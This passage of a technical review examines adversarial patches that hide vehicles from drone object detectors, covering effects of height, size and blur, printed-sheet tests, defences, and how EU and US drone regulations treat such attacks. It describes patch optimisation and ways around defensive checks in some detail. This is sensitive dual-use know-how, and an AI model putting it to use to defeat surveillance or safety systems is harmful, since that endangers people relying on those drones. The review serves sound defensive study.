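| Same patch, picture 640 pixels wide | 8.5 × 8.5 pixels (73) | 4.7 × 4.7 pixels (22) |
| Narrowest visible pair of stripes, picture 640 pixels wide | 23 cm | 42 cm |

The last row follows because a light stripe and a dark stripe need at least one pixel each. At a height of 90 metres, only about two such pairs fit across the patch, and any finer pattern blurs into an even tone.

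As the drone climbs, the car and the patch on it shrink at the same rate in the image, so the patch always covers the same share of the car. Both lose detail, and only measurements can show which is affected more.

### Two results that seem to disagree

Shrestha and colleagues reported success rates of up to 80%. They used VisDrone, a collection of over 10,000 drone photographs taken from many heights and angles, and pasted a patch covering 30% of each object's bounding box. In their main test, the patch hid 78% of the cars that the small YOLOv5 detector had found without it. The same patch hid 76% when they trained that detector from different starting weights, and 69% to 79% with the large version.

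Sun, Guo and colleagues (2024) separated their results by height in *EVD4UAV*. They photographed 90,886 vehicles from almost directly above, at 50, 70 and 90 metres, and pasted a patch onto the middle of each vehicle. Their measure, mAP50, runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many vehicles the detector finds with how many of its boxes are false. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together. The table shows the scores under white-box attacks.

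| Detector | No patch, all heights | Patch, 50 m | Patch, 70 m | Patch, 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| DETR | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

All three patches were weakest at 90 metres, though the one for YOLOv8 worked best at 70. Sun and colleagues conclude that none of their three attack methods stays effective across heights. But two of the methods, both black-box attacks, had little effect to begin with. One made vehicles look like boats to a general image-and-text model, and the other made the vehicles' features as unusual as possible. Against YOLOv8, their average scores were 0.91 and 0.97, compared with 0.96 for a patch of random noise.

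The white-box results are closer to each other than the headline figures suggest. On the small YOLOv5, Shrestha and colleagues' patch lowered mAP50 for cars from 0.87 to 0.27, a fall of 69%. For YOLOv8, Sun and colleagues' average fell by 60%, with falls of 66% at 50 metres, 90% at 70 metres and 25% at 90 metres. Shrestha and colleagues didn't break their results down by height, so their patch could also be less effective in photographs taken from high up.

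The findings differ more on how well patches transfer between models. Sun and colleagues' YOLOv8 patch lowered DETR's score to 0.31 at 50 metres but only to 0.86 at 90. Their Faster R-CNN patch hardly affected YOLOv8 at any height. Shrestha and colleagues transferred their patch only between versions of YOLOv5, and they suggest it transferred so well because those versions share similar components. The DETR numbers also need caution because the YOLOv8 patch did more damage to DETR at 50 metres than DETR's own patch did, so the attack on DETR can't have been the strongest possible.

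Success rates are even harder to compare than mAP50. With a patch covering 20% of the bounding box, Shrestha and colleagues hid 41% of cars from the small version of YOLOv5. Pathak and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, report a success rate of 85% with the same detector, relative patch size and dataset. The 85% is an average over four types of vehicle and many detection thresholds, while the 41% is for cars alone.

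### Patches wider than the roof

Sun and colleagues' patches measured 50, 40 and 30 pixels across at the three heights. With the lens assumed above, each would be about 2 metres wide on the ground, as wide as a whole car and wider than its roof. They also tried smaller copies of the YOLOv8 patch:

| Approximate width on the ground | YOLOv8 score at 50 m | At 70 m | At 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
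| 1.5 m | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| 1 m (0.7 m at 90 m) | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The one-metre patch, the most realistic size for a car roof, had no effect at 70 metres or above. A van or bus has room for a larger one. In *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection*, Chen and Chu (2024) review an earlier experiment on images of military targets, in which larger patches hid the target better but were easier to notice.

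Part of a patch's effect comes from covering the object. On VisDrone, random noise lowered Shrestha and colleagues' score for all objects on the small YOLOv5 from 0.66 to 0.40, and the optimised patch lowered it to 0.11. Pathak and colleagues found that a plain grey square over a fifth of the box hid 53% of vehicles on average across seven detectors. In Sun and colleagues' photographs, a plain cover made almost no difference. The vehicles in those photographs are in clear view from above, and the detectors find nearly all of them. Many VisDrone objects are small or seen at an angle, so covering part of them may be enough to make a detector miss them.

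In the GuardAI project's 2026 measurements, which also used VisDrone and YOLOv5, Pikoulis and colleagues pasted on unoptimised patches. Grey squares cut the detector's average precision from 0.99 to 0.17 and random noise cut it to 0.18, with reported success rates of 58% and 47%. Smaller white and checkerboard patches succeeded in 30% and 43% of cases. The team concludes that an attacker may not need a sophisticated pattern. But the grey and random patches measured 64 by 64 pixels, which could be large enough to cover a small vehicle completely, so their success may reflect hidden vehicles rather than a weakness in the detector. The initial score of 0.99 also suggests unusually easy scenes, since Pathak and colleagues' detectors reached only 0.54 to 0.61 on VisDrone.

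### Patterns that survive blur

A drone's height and movement can remove fine detail from its view of a patch, so an attacker can design the patch without that detail. *Towards Robust Physical Adversarial Attacks on UAV Object Detection* (2025) describes a method that penalises fine patterns and repeatedly blurs the patch in random directions while optimising it. The lowest fifth of the frequency range, which represents broad shapes, contains 77% of the finished pattern's energy, compared with 52% for an ordinary patch.

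The researchers pasted the ordinary and smoother patches onto vehicles in VisDrone images and simulated the blur of a moving camera. As the blur grew from 1 pixel to 8, the success rate fell from 88% to 42% for the ordinary patch and from 88% to 62% for the smoother one. Without blur, the smoother patch hid more than 84% of vehicles from each of four YOLO detectors.

Vehicle size made almost no difference. With a blur of 5 pixels, the smoother patch hid about 65% of vehicles smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and the same share of those larger than 96 by 96. The test counts every missed vehicle as a success for the patch, and blur makes vehicles harder to find anyway, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the weak results at 90 metres. On a vehicle 32 pixels wide, the patch is at most 11 pixels wide, so a blur of 8 pixels would smear most of it. Running the detector on blurred pictures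 without patches would show how much of the 65% is due to the pattern.

An 8-pixel blur is also severe. With the camera assumed above, a drone at a height of 50 metres would have to move 31 centimetres during one exposure to produce it. At 10 metres per second that takes a thirtieth of a second, which is a long exposure for daylight.

### Printed sheets filmed from above

All the results so far come from patches pasted into stored pictures, with exact colours and perfect placement. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compares pasted patches with printed ones against a YOLOv3 detector. One design was a sheet of about one square metre on the car's roof, and the other was a set of long strips on the ground around the car. The table gives the detector's average score for the car as a share of its score without a patch.

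| Printed patch | Filmed from | Share of normal score |
|---|---|---|
| Roof sheet, side street | about 40 m | 20–34% |
| Ground strips, side street | about 40 m | 43% and 75% |
| Roof sheet, car park | about 60 m | 21%, 51% and 75% |

With the sheets on their roofs, cars kept an average of 27% of their normal detection score at 40 metres and 49% at 60 metres. If the normal score is 0.95, those averages are 0.26 and 0.46, so a detector with a threshold of 0.4 would miss the car at 40 metres and detect it at 60. Height may not explain the difference, because the places and some of the cars also differed and there are only three measurements from 60 metres. The table also has no results for a blank sheet, so some of the drop may come from covering the roof rather than from the adversarial pattern. In the pasted tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered the score by 29%.

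These filmed results may not be new. Woo and Lee's table gives a range of 25% to 80% and cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, which Chen and Chu describe as lowering detection scores by 25% to 85%. It is safer to count the two reports as one body of evidence until someone repeats the experiment.

Woo and Lee's main finding, that the ground strips work best when pasted and the roof sheet works best when printed, holds for the reduction in the detector's confidence but not for mAP. When pasted, the strips reduced confidence by 86% and the roof sheet by 73%, but the roof sheet left a lower mAP (6.0% compared with 7.5%). Judged by actual detections, the roof sheet was therefore the better design in both settings. Their conclusion that simulating rain, fog and snow during optimisation doesn't help the attacker also depends on the measure. Patches made this way reduced confidence less in all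 six comparisons but left a lower mAP in all six.

A one-metre sheet that works from 40 metres, and sometimes from 60, is still a stronger result than Sun and colleagues' one-metre patch would suggest. Part of the reason is probably that Woo and Lee's detector was weaker to begin with. Their YOLOv3 scored only 56% mAP without any patch, while YOLOv8 scored 99% on Sun and colleagues' photographs.

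### Restoring what the patch covers

Pathak and colleagues' defence removes the patch before the detector sees the picture. It works as follows:

1. Take drone photographs and paste pieces of ordinary texture over parts of the vehicles. Adversarial patches look much like such textures, so the defender doesn't need any real ones.
2. Train a small network to turn each altered photograph back into the original, by minimising the squared error over all pixels.
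3. In flight, pass every picture through this network first and give the result to the detector, which stays unchanged.

The attack's success rate fell from 84% to 59% on average over the seven detectors. That is an improvement, but it leaves the drone badly exposed, since the attack still succeeds more often than a grey square, which hides 53% of vehicles from detectors with no defence. The network has only 1.2 million weights and added about 4% to the processing time per picture. Pathak and colleagues don't give its speed on a drone's own computer. The method also doesn't alert the operator when someone has tried to hide a vehicle.

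They tested printed patches on 1:50 scale toy cars with a camera 1 to 6 feet above them, equivalent to real heights of 15 to 91 metres. In the published example, the network removes the patch and the detector finds the car again, but they give no success rate for these tests. They also did not test an adaptive attack, and they expect the network to miss patterns unlike its training textures.

Pikoulis and colleagues' SaliSAM needs no training for the recovery step:

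1. Run the detector on the picture and mark the areas that produce unusually strong activations inside it, as a patch tends to do.
2. Use Segment Anything, a general-purpose network, to divide the same picture into regions with exact outlines.
3. Treat the regions that overlap the marked areas as the patch.
4. Fill them in to match their surroundings, then run the detector on the repaired picture.

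The team tested this on ordinary photographs taken from the ground. It recovered 86% of successfully attacked pictures in a collection of pictures of people and 56% in a more varied collection. When several objects carried patches, the rates were 78% and 37%. It also spoiled the detector's results on 1.0% of clean pictures in the first collection and 2.4% in the second. At 20 frames a second, those rates would spoil the results for about one frame every five seconds and one every two seconds, respectively.

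SaliSAM may perform worse on aerial images. Segment Anything may not outline a patch a few pixels wide separately, and if it outlines the whole car instead, the filling step could replace the car with road. SaliSAM also processes every picture, attacked or not, and the team plans to try more efficient segmentation networks. They report neither its speed on drone hardware nor any tests against adaptive attacks.

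### Seconds per picture

Pikoulis and colleagues did measure the speed of a different defence, VisionGuard, on a small onboard computer, Nvidia's Jetson Xavier NX. This VisionGuard is unrelated to the motion check of the same name in the FlyTrap tests. It is a diffusion model that removes noise from a picture in small steps and is meant to remove an adversarial perturbation along with it. Standard models need about 1,000 steps, but VisionGuard skips most of them and uses as few as 30.

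On a set of aerial scenes, PGD cut an undefended classifier's accuracy from 87% to 0%. VisionGuard restored it to 63%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 87% to 71%. That 16-point drop affects every normal flight, which is a serious drawback if attacks are rare.

The onboard computer cleaned five tiny pictures a second but took 7.6 seconds for each larger photograph of a face. A compressed version took 3.1 seconds, and a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 31 metres in that time. That delay may be acceptable for a survey that someone will read later, but not for steering.

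VisionGuard is the only one of these defences that the team tested with an adaptive attack, which approximates gradients through the cleaning process. Accuracy on the face photographs under this attack was 78%, which Pikoulis and colleagues attribute to the method masking the gradients. Defensive distillation once looked strong for much the same reason, so the figure needs confirming with attacks that don't use gradients. None of these tests used patches.

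### Comparing detection with segmentation

Some drones also run a segmentation network, which labels every pixel. Pikoulis and colleagues propose comparing its output with the detector's. For each of the $n$ boxes, the software finds the most common pixel label $m_i$ inside the box and checks whether it matches the detector's class $c_i$:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[c_i = m_i]$$

A low score $C$ suggests an attack. The team reports that $C$ often drops noticeably even when the detector's accuracy stays fairly high, but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. They say the most critical case for future work is an attacker who keeps the two networks in agreement.

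A more basic problem is that the check misses hidden objects, because it only examines boxes that the detector has drawn. If ten cars are in view and patches hide four of them, the other six boxes still match their pixel labels, so $C$ is a perfect 1. To find the hidden cars, the software would also have to look for regions labelled "car" that have no box. A patch computed only for the detector might leave those labels intact.

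An infrared camera can also provide a second set of detections. Pikoulis and colleagues added random noise to paired colour and infrared pictures of vehicles seen from above. The colour detector then found 60% of the vehicles, and combining both detectors' boxes found 93%. But 48% of the combined boxes were false, compared with 40% for colour alone. A patch optimised against both cameras at once defeated the combined detection.

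The drone could also check for hidden objects by flying at a second height. With Sun and colleagues' two-metre patch, YOLOv8 scored 0.10 at 70 metres and 0.75 at 90 metres, while without a patch it worked equally well at both heights. A second pass 20 metres higher would therefore have found many of the hidden vehicles without any new software, though the drone would have to fly the route twice. To defeat this check, an attacker would need a pattern that works at both heights, and the size of the vehicle limits how large that pattern can be. Nobody seems to have tested this as a defence.

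## How drone safety rules treat deliberate attacks on perception

A drone operator who wants approval for a risky flight has to show that the flight is unlikely to kill anyone. In Europe the usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's version of the latest edition, SORA 2.5. This version covers accidents in detail but excludes security from its scope.

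European rules divide drone flights into three categories (Vivalda, Vivalda and Vivalda, 2026, *Reducing risks and time of inspection of critical infrastructures*). Flights in the "open" category need no prior approval, but the pilot has to keep the drone in sight. The "certified" category has rules like those for manned aircraft. SORA is for the "specific" category, which lies between the two.

### Ground risk, air risk and assurance levels

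SORA's target for ground risk is fewer than one death per million flight hours among people not involved in the flight. For collisions with manned aircraft, the limit is one per 10 million flight hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace and one per billion where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart. These limits are meant to ensure that drones endanger outsiders no more than manned aviation does.

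The ground risk class depends on the drone's size and top speed and on how many people live below:

| People per square kilometre | Drone up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Drone up to 3 m and 35 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uninvolved (controlled area) | 1 | 1 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 |

An operator can lower the class, for example by fitting a parachute or flying when few people are outdoors. Each point the class drops represents a roughly tenfold reduction in risk. If the final class is above 7, the flight belongs in the certified category.

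The air risk class runs from a to d and reflects how often the drone would encounter manned aircraft. Very low flights close to obstacles can count as class a, where such encounters are extremely rare.

The ground and air risk classes together determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), which runs from I to VI. A one-metre drone inspecting a bridge in a suburb with 4,000 people per square kilometre has a ground risk class of 5, which combined with air risk class a gives SAIL IV. If the operator flies when few people are about and posts observers to watch the ground, the ground risk class can fall to 3, which lowers the SAIL to II.

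At a higher SAIL, the operator must give stricter proof that it meets 17 safety objectives, such as crew training, maintenance and reliable design. Up to SAIL III, the authorities may accept a declaration from the drone's designer. SAIL IV requires a design verification report from EASA, and SAIL V and VI require a type certificate.

SORA and machine-learning researchers use the word "robustness" differently. In SORA, the robustness of a safety measure is the lower of two ratings, one for how well the measure reduces risk and one for how certain that reduction is. A drone's safety measures can have high robustness even if its neural network fails when someone changes each pixel slightly.

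The lightest drones have to meet the fewest requirements. A drone that weighs up to 250 grams and flies no faster than 25 metres per second is in ground risk class 1 everywhere except over crowds, and Vivalda and colleagues point out that it can therefore qualify for SAIL I. This group includes the Crazyflie and the DJI Mini 4 Pro, two of the drones that researchers have attacked in flight. Much recreational flying with such drones falls in the open category, which requires no SORA.

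### Calculating the risk from attacks

The rate of deaths caused by attacks is a product of three numbers:

$$R = a \times s \times h$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempted attacks per flight hour, $s$ is the chance that an attempt makes the operator lose control of the drone, and $h$ is the chance that a loss of control kills a bystander.

SORA's structure gives a rough value for $h$. In public comments published by EASA, one commenter estimates that about 1 in 1,000 losses of control at SAIL III causes a death. A target of one death per million flight hours then allows one loss of control per 1,000 hours. If ordinary failures account for half of this, attacks may add at most 0.5 deaths per million hours. The values in the table are invented, apart from the 1 in 1,000.

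| Attempted attacks | Chance of success | Chance that a loss of control kills | Added deaths per million flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 hours | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 5 |
| 1 in 100 hours | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 50% | 1 in 50 | 10 |

A defence that cuts the success rate from 50% to 5% reduces successful attacks as much as a tenfold drop in attempts would, though it may do less in practice because an attacker who fails can try again.

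The last row matters because an attacker may be able to choose where the drone goes. When EASA considers a drone that leaves its approved area, it assumes that the direction and duration of the flight are random, and it uses the average population density of the surroundings. For a small drone, the surroundings extend at least 5 kilometres and cover about 80 square kilometres. A market square of 100 by 100 metres is about one 8,000th of that area, so a drone that comes down at random would rarely hit it, but an attacker could aim for it. No published attack has led a drone anywhere near 5 kilometres, but the assumption of randomness doesn't suit an attack that controls direction, such as Hanfeld and colleagues' flying patches.

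Fleet-wide averages can also hide a serious local risk. Suppose attackers make 10 attempts in 100,000 flight hours, all during the 100 hours flown at one disputed site. If half of them cause a loss of control, and there is one death per 1,000 losses of control, the fleet average is 0.05 deaths per million flight hours, far below the target, but the rate at the site is 50 per million.

Attacks can also make many drones fail together. If several drones run the same neural network, one universal perturbation or printed pattern may work on all of them, whereas a worn motor bearing affects only one drone. EASA recommends looking for shared causes of failure when several drones fly together, as in a light show.

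### Why flight records can't supply the success rate

EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) confirms that designers may use functional tests as evidence up to SAIL III. These tests work well for ordinary failures. If a drone flies 3,000 hours without losing control, the true rate of such losses is below one per 1,000 hours with about 95% confidence, as long as later flights resemble the tests.

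Adversarial perturbations are so specific that they almost never occur by chance, so flying through ordinary sensor noise doesn't test a drone's resistance to them. A drone could fly for a million hours without a perception failure and still fail every time someone attacked it. Because nobody attacked the drone during those hours, they provide no information about how likely an attack is to succeed.

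Measuring the attack success rate $s$ requires attacking the drone, as the FlyTrap team did with commercial models, and the result depends on the attacker's skill. Most attackers would probably be less skilled than these researchers, which makes $s$ lower. But a better attack can suddenly raise $s$ without any change to the drone, much as Carlini and Wagner's attack did against distilled classifiers. An approval that relies on a measured $s$ would therefore need an expiry date, or at least a new test whenever a stronger attack appears.

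The number of attempts is even harder to estimate. Components fail at a fairly stable rate, but attacks depend on motive and opportunity and may become more common once one has succeeded.

### Missed defects and flight hours

These calculations leave out the harm from a missed crack, because SORA counts only fatal injuries to people outside the operation from short-lived events such as a crash. If a patch makes an inspection network label a cracked pier as safe, the drone stays under control and lands normally. Any deaths come months or years after the flight, and nobody would record them as drone fatalities.

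Flight hours are also the wrong unit for this harm. Suppose a bridge inspection takes two hours and misses one dangerous crack, a rate of 0.5 per flight hour. If a faster drone finishes in one hour and misses the same crack, the rate doubles although the bridge is in the same condition. Missed defects per structure, or per hundred known defects, would be a better measure.

EASA leaves damage to critical infrastructure out of SORA because countries differ in how sensitive they are to it. It recommends assessing that risk separately with the organisation responsible for the infrastructure. This advice seems to be about drones hitting power lines or similar structures, but a bridge owner could also use such an assessment to ask how the operator would notice an adversarial patch.

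At the suburban bridge, the operator lowered the operation from SAIL IV to SAIL II by keeping people away from the flight. This made the flight safer and reduced the demands on the drone's design, but the risk of missing a crack stayed the same.

### What applies in December 2026

| Rule | Status | Does it mention adversarial inputs? | Does it require a test against them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORA 2.5, European version | In use since 2025 | Not in its main text | No |
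| European aviation information-security rules (Part-IS) | In force | Not specifically | No, each organisation manages its own risks |
| EASA's proposal on AI trustworthiness | Proposal | It responds to a part of the AI Act that does | Depends on the final text |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Reaches drones mainly through aviation rules | Yes | It requires measures "where appropriate" but leaves the method open |
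| US proposal for flights beyond the operator's sight (Part 108) | Proposed in August 2025 | No | No |

The JARUS edition of SORA 2.5 contained detailed cybersecurity requirements, but EASA removed them as "insufficiently proportionate" and sent JARUS a report for future revisions. EASA still recommends a cybersecurity vulnerability assessment, particularly above SAIL III, but an assessor could reasonably follow that recommendation by examining only passwords and radio links. National authorities may also consider cybersecurity as an additional harm when they decide on an application.

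Drones in classes C2 and C3, two of the heavier classes in the open category, need communication links that resist unlawful interference, according to Autonomy Global's *Securing the Skies*. If that protection covered the video, it would make Tian and colleagues' attack on DroNet harder, but it has no effect on a pattern placed in front of the camera.

*Civil Aviation Cybersecurity* (Akyurek, 2026) describes Part-IS, a set of rules that require aviation organisations to identify and reduce information-security risks that could affect safety. The rules have applied to design and production organisations since October 2025 and to air operators, among others, since February 2026. A company that designs a drone for SAIL V or VI would probably fall under them, since such a drone needs a type certificate. Many small drone operators probably don't fall under them. A covered company could include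 adversarial inputs in its list of risks, but the rules don't specify how to test for them.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists attacks to guard against, including inputs designed to make a model err, which it calls adversarial examples. The article also directs the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) aims to inform that work. The Act does not specify a perturbation budget, which attacks to test, or a pass mark.

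A draft European standard on cybersecurity for AI, *prEN 18282*, may fill part of the gap. According to its entry in the iTeh Standards catalogue, it covers adversarial examples and gives objective criteria for judging whether a protective measure is good enough. The catalogue lists it for 12 January 2027. The criteria would be most useful if they required testing against adaptive attacks.

The AI Act applies to civil aviation only in a limited way and leaves the detailed requirements to aviation law, so EASA's rules will determine the requirements for a drone's steering network. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that an amending law in July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the duties for AI safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028. That date is not a deadline for a drone's steering network to pass an Article 15 test.

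Article 15 might apply to an inspection network sooner and more directly. Duties for high-risk uses in critical infrastructure start on 2 December 2027. Software that looks for damage on a road bridge or power line could be subject to them if it counts as a safety component of that infrastructure. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026.

**EASA's AI rules.** In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the section of the AI Act containing Article 15. The document that launched this work, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists drone makers and operators among those affected. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general framework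 to individual areas of aviation.

EASA's first proposal would not cover many of the drones in the attack research, even if EASA adopted it unchanged. It covers systems that assist or cooperate with people, not drones that fly without human intervention. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (2025) describes it as covering supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. That leaves out flight policies trained by reinforcement learning, such as the one Hickling and colleagues attacked. A concept paper that EASA released in June 2026 extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and advanced automation, but it isn't binding.

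In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants, including whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, whether the model is robust, and how the applicant would detect cyber threats after deployment. The paper doesn't mention adversarial inputs. An authority could use any of these questions to ask for an attack test, but an applicant could also answer them with tests in fog and poor light.

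In the United States, small-drone pilots generally need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration to fly a drone out of their sight. In August 2025 the agency proposed Part 108, a general set of rules for such flights. Its cybersecurity requirements concern unauthorised electronic access to the drone and the operator's systems. They would cover an attack that alters the video stream, but hardly one that involves holding a printed pattern up to the camera. The final wording may differ.

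### No known case outside research

There seems to be no public record of anyone using an adversarial perturbation against a drone outside research. Camouflage and decoys are old techniques that may well confuse a neural network, but they count as adversarial perturbations only if someone designed them to mislead a model.

One explanation is that attackers have easier means. An attacker with a jammer can cut a drone's radio link or drown out its satellite signal without knowing anything about its neural network, and the same jammer works on many drone models. Someone who wants to hide a crack can paint over it. An adversarial patch takes expertise, a suitable model to compute it on, and some luck with distance and light. If this explanation is right, attempts are rare and will stay rare until the easier methods stop working.

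Such attacks may also have happened without anyone recognising them. Vision networks make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them, so an investigator who finds that a drone has hit a tree has little reason to suspect an attack. A perturbation on the video link leaves no trace unless the operator stored the frames, and an attacker can remove a printed pattern afterwards. An attack that makes an inspection model miss a crack produces no incident to investigate.

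The lack of reports is better evidence about some attacks than others. If a patterned umbrella pulled in a stranger's drone, the pilot would see it on screen, and a recording might end up online. For altered inspection images, the lack of reports is very weak evidence. Zero known cases is statistically compatible with an expected total of up to about three recognised attacks. If people recognise only one attack in a hundred, there could have been as many as 300.

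Better records would help to distinguish the two explanations. EASA plans to collect data on drone use and occurrences from operators. If occurrence reports included the camera frames, the network's outputs and the model version, an investigator could rerun the images through the network and look for a pattern that caused the error.
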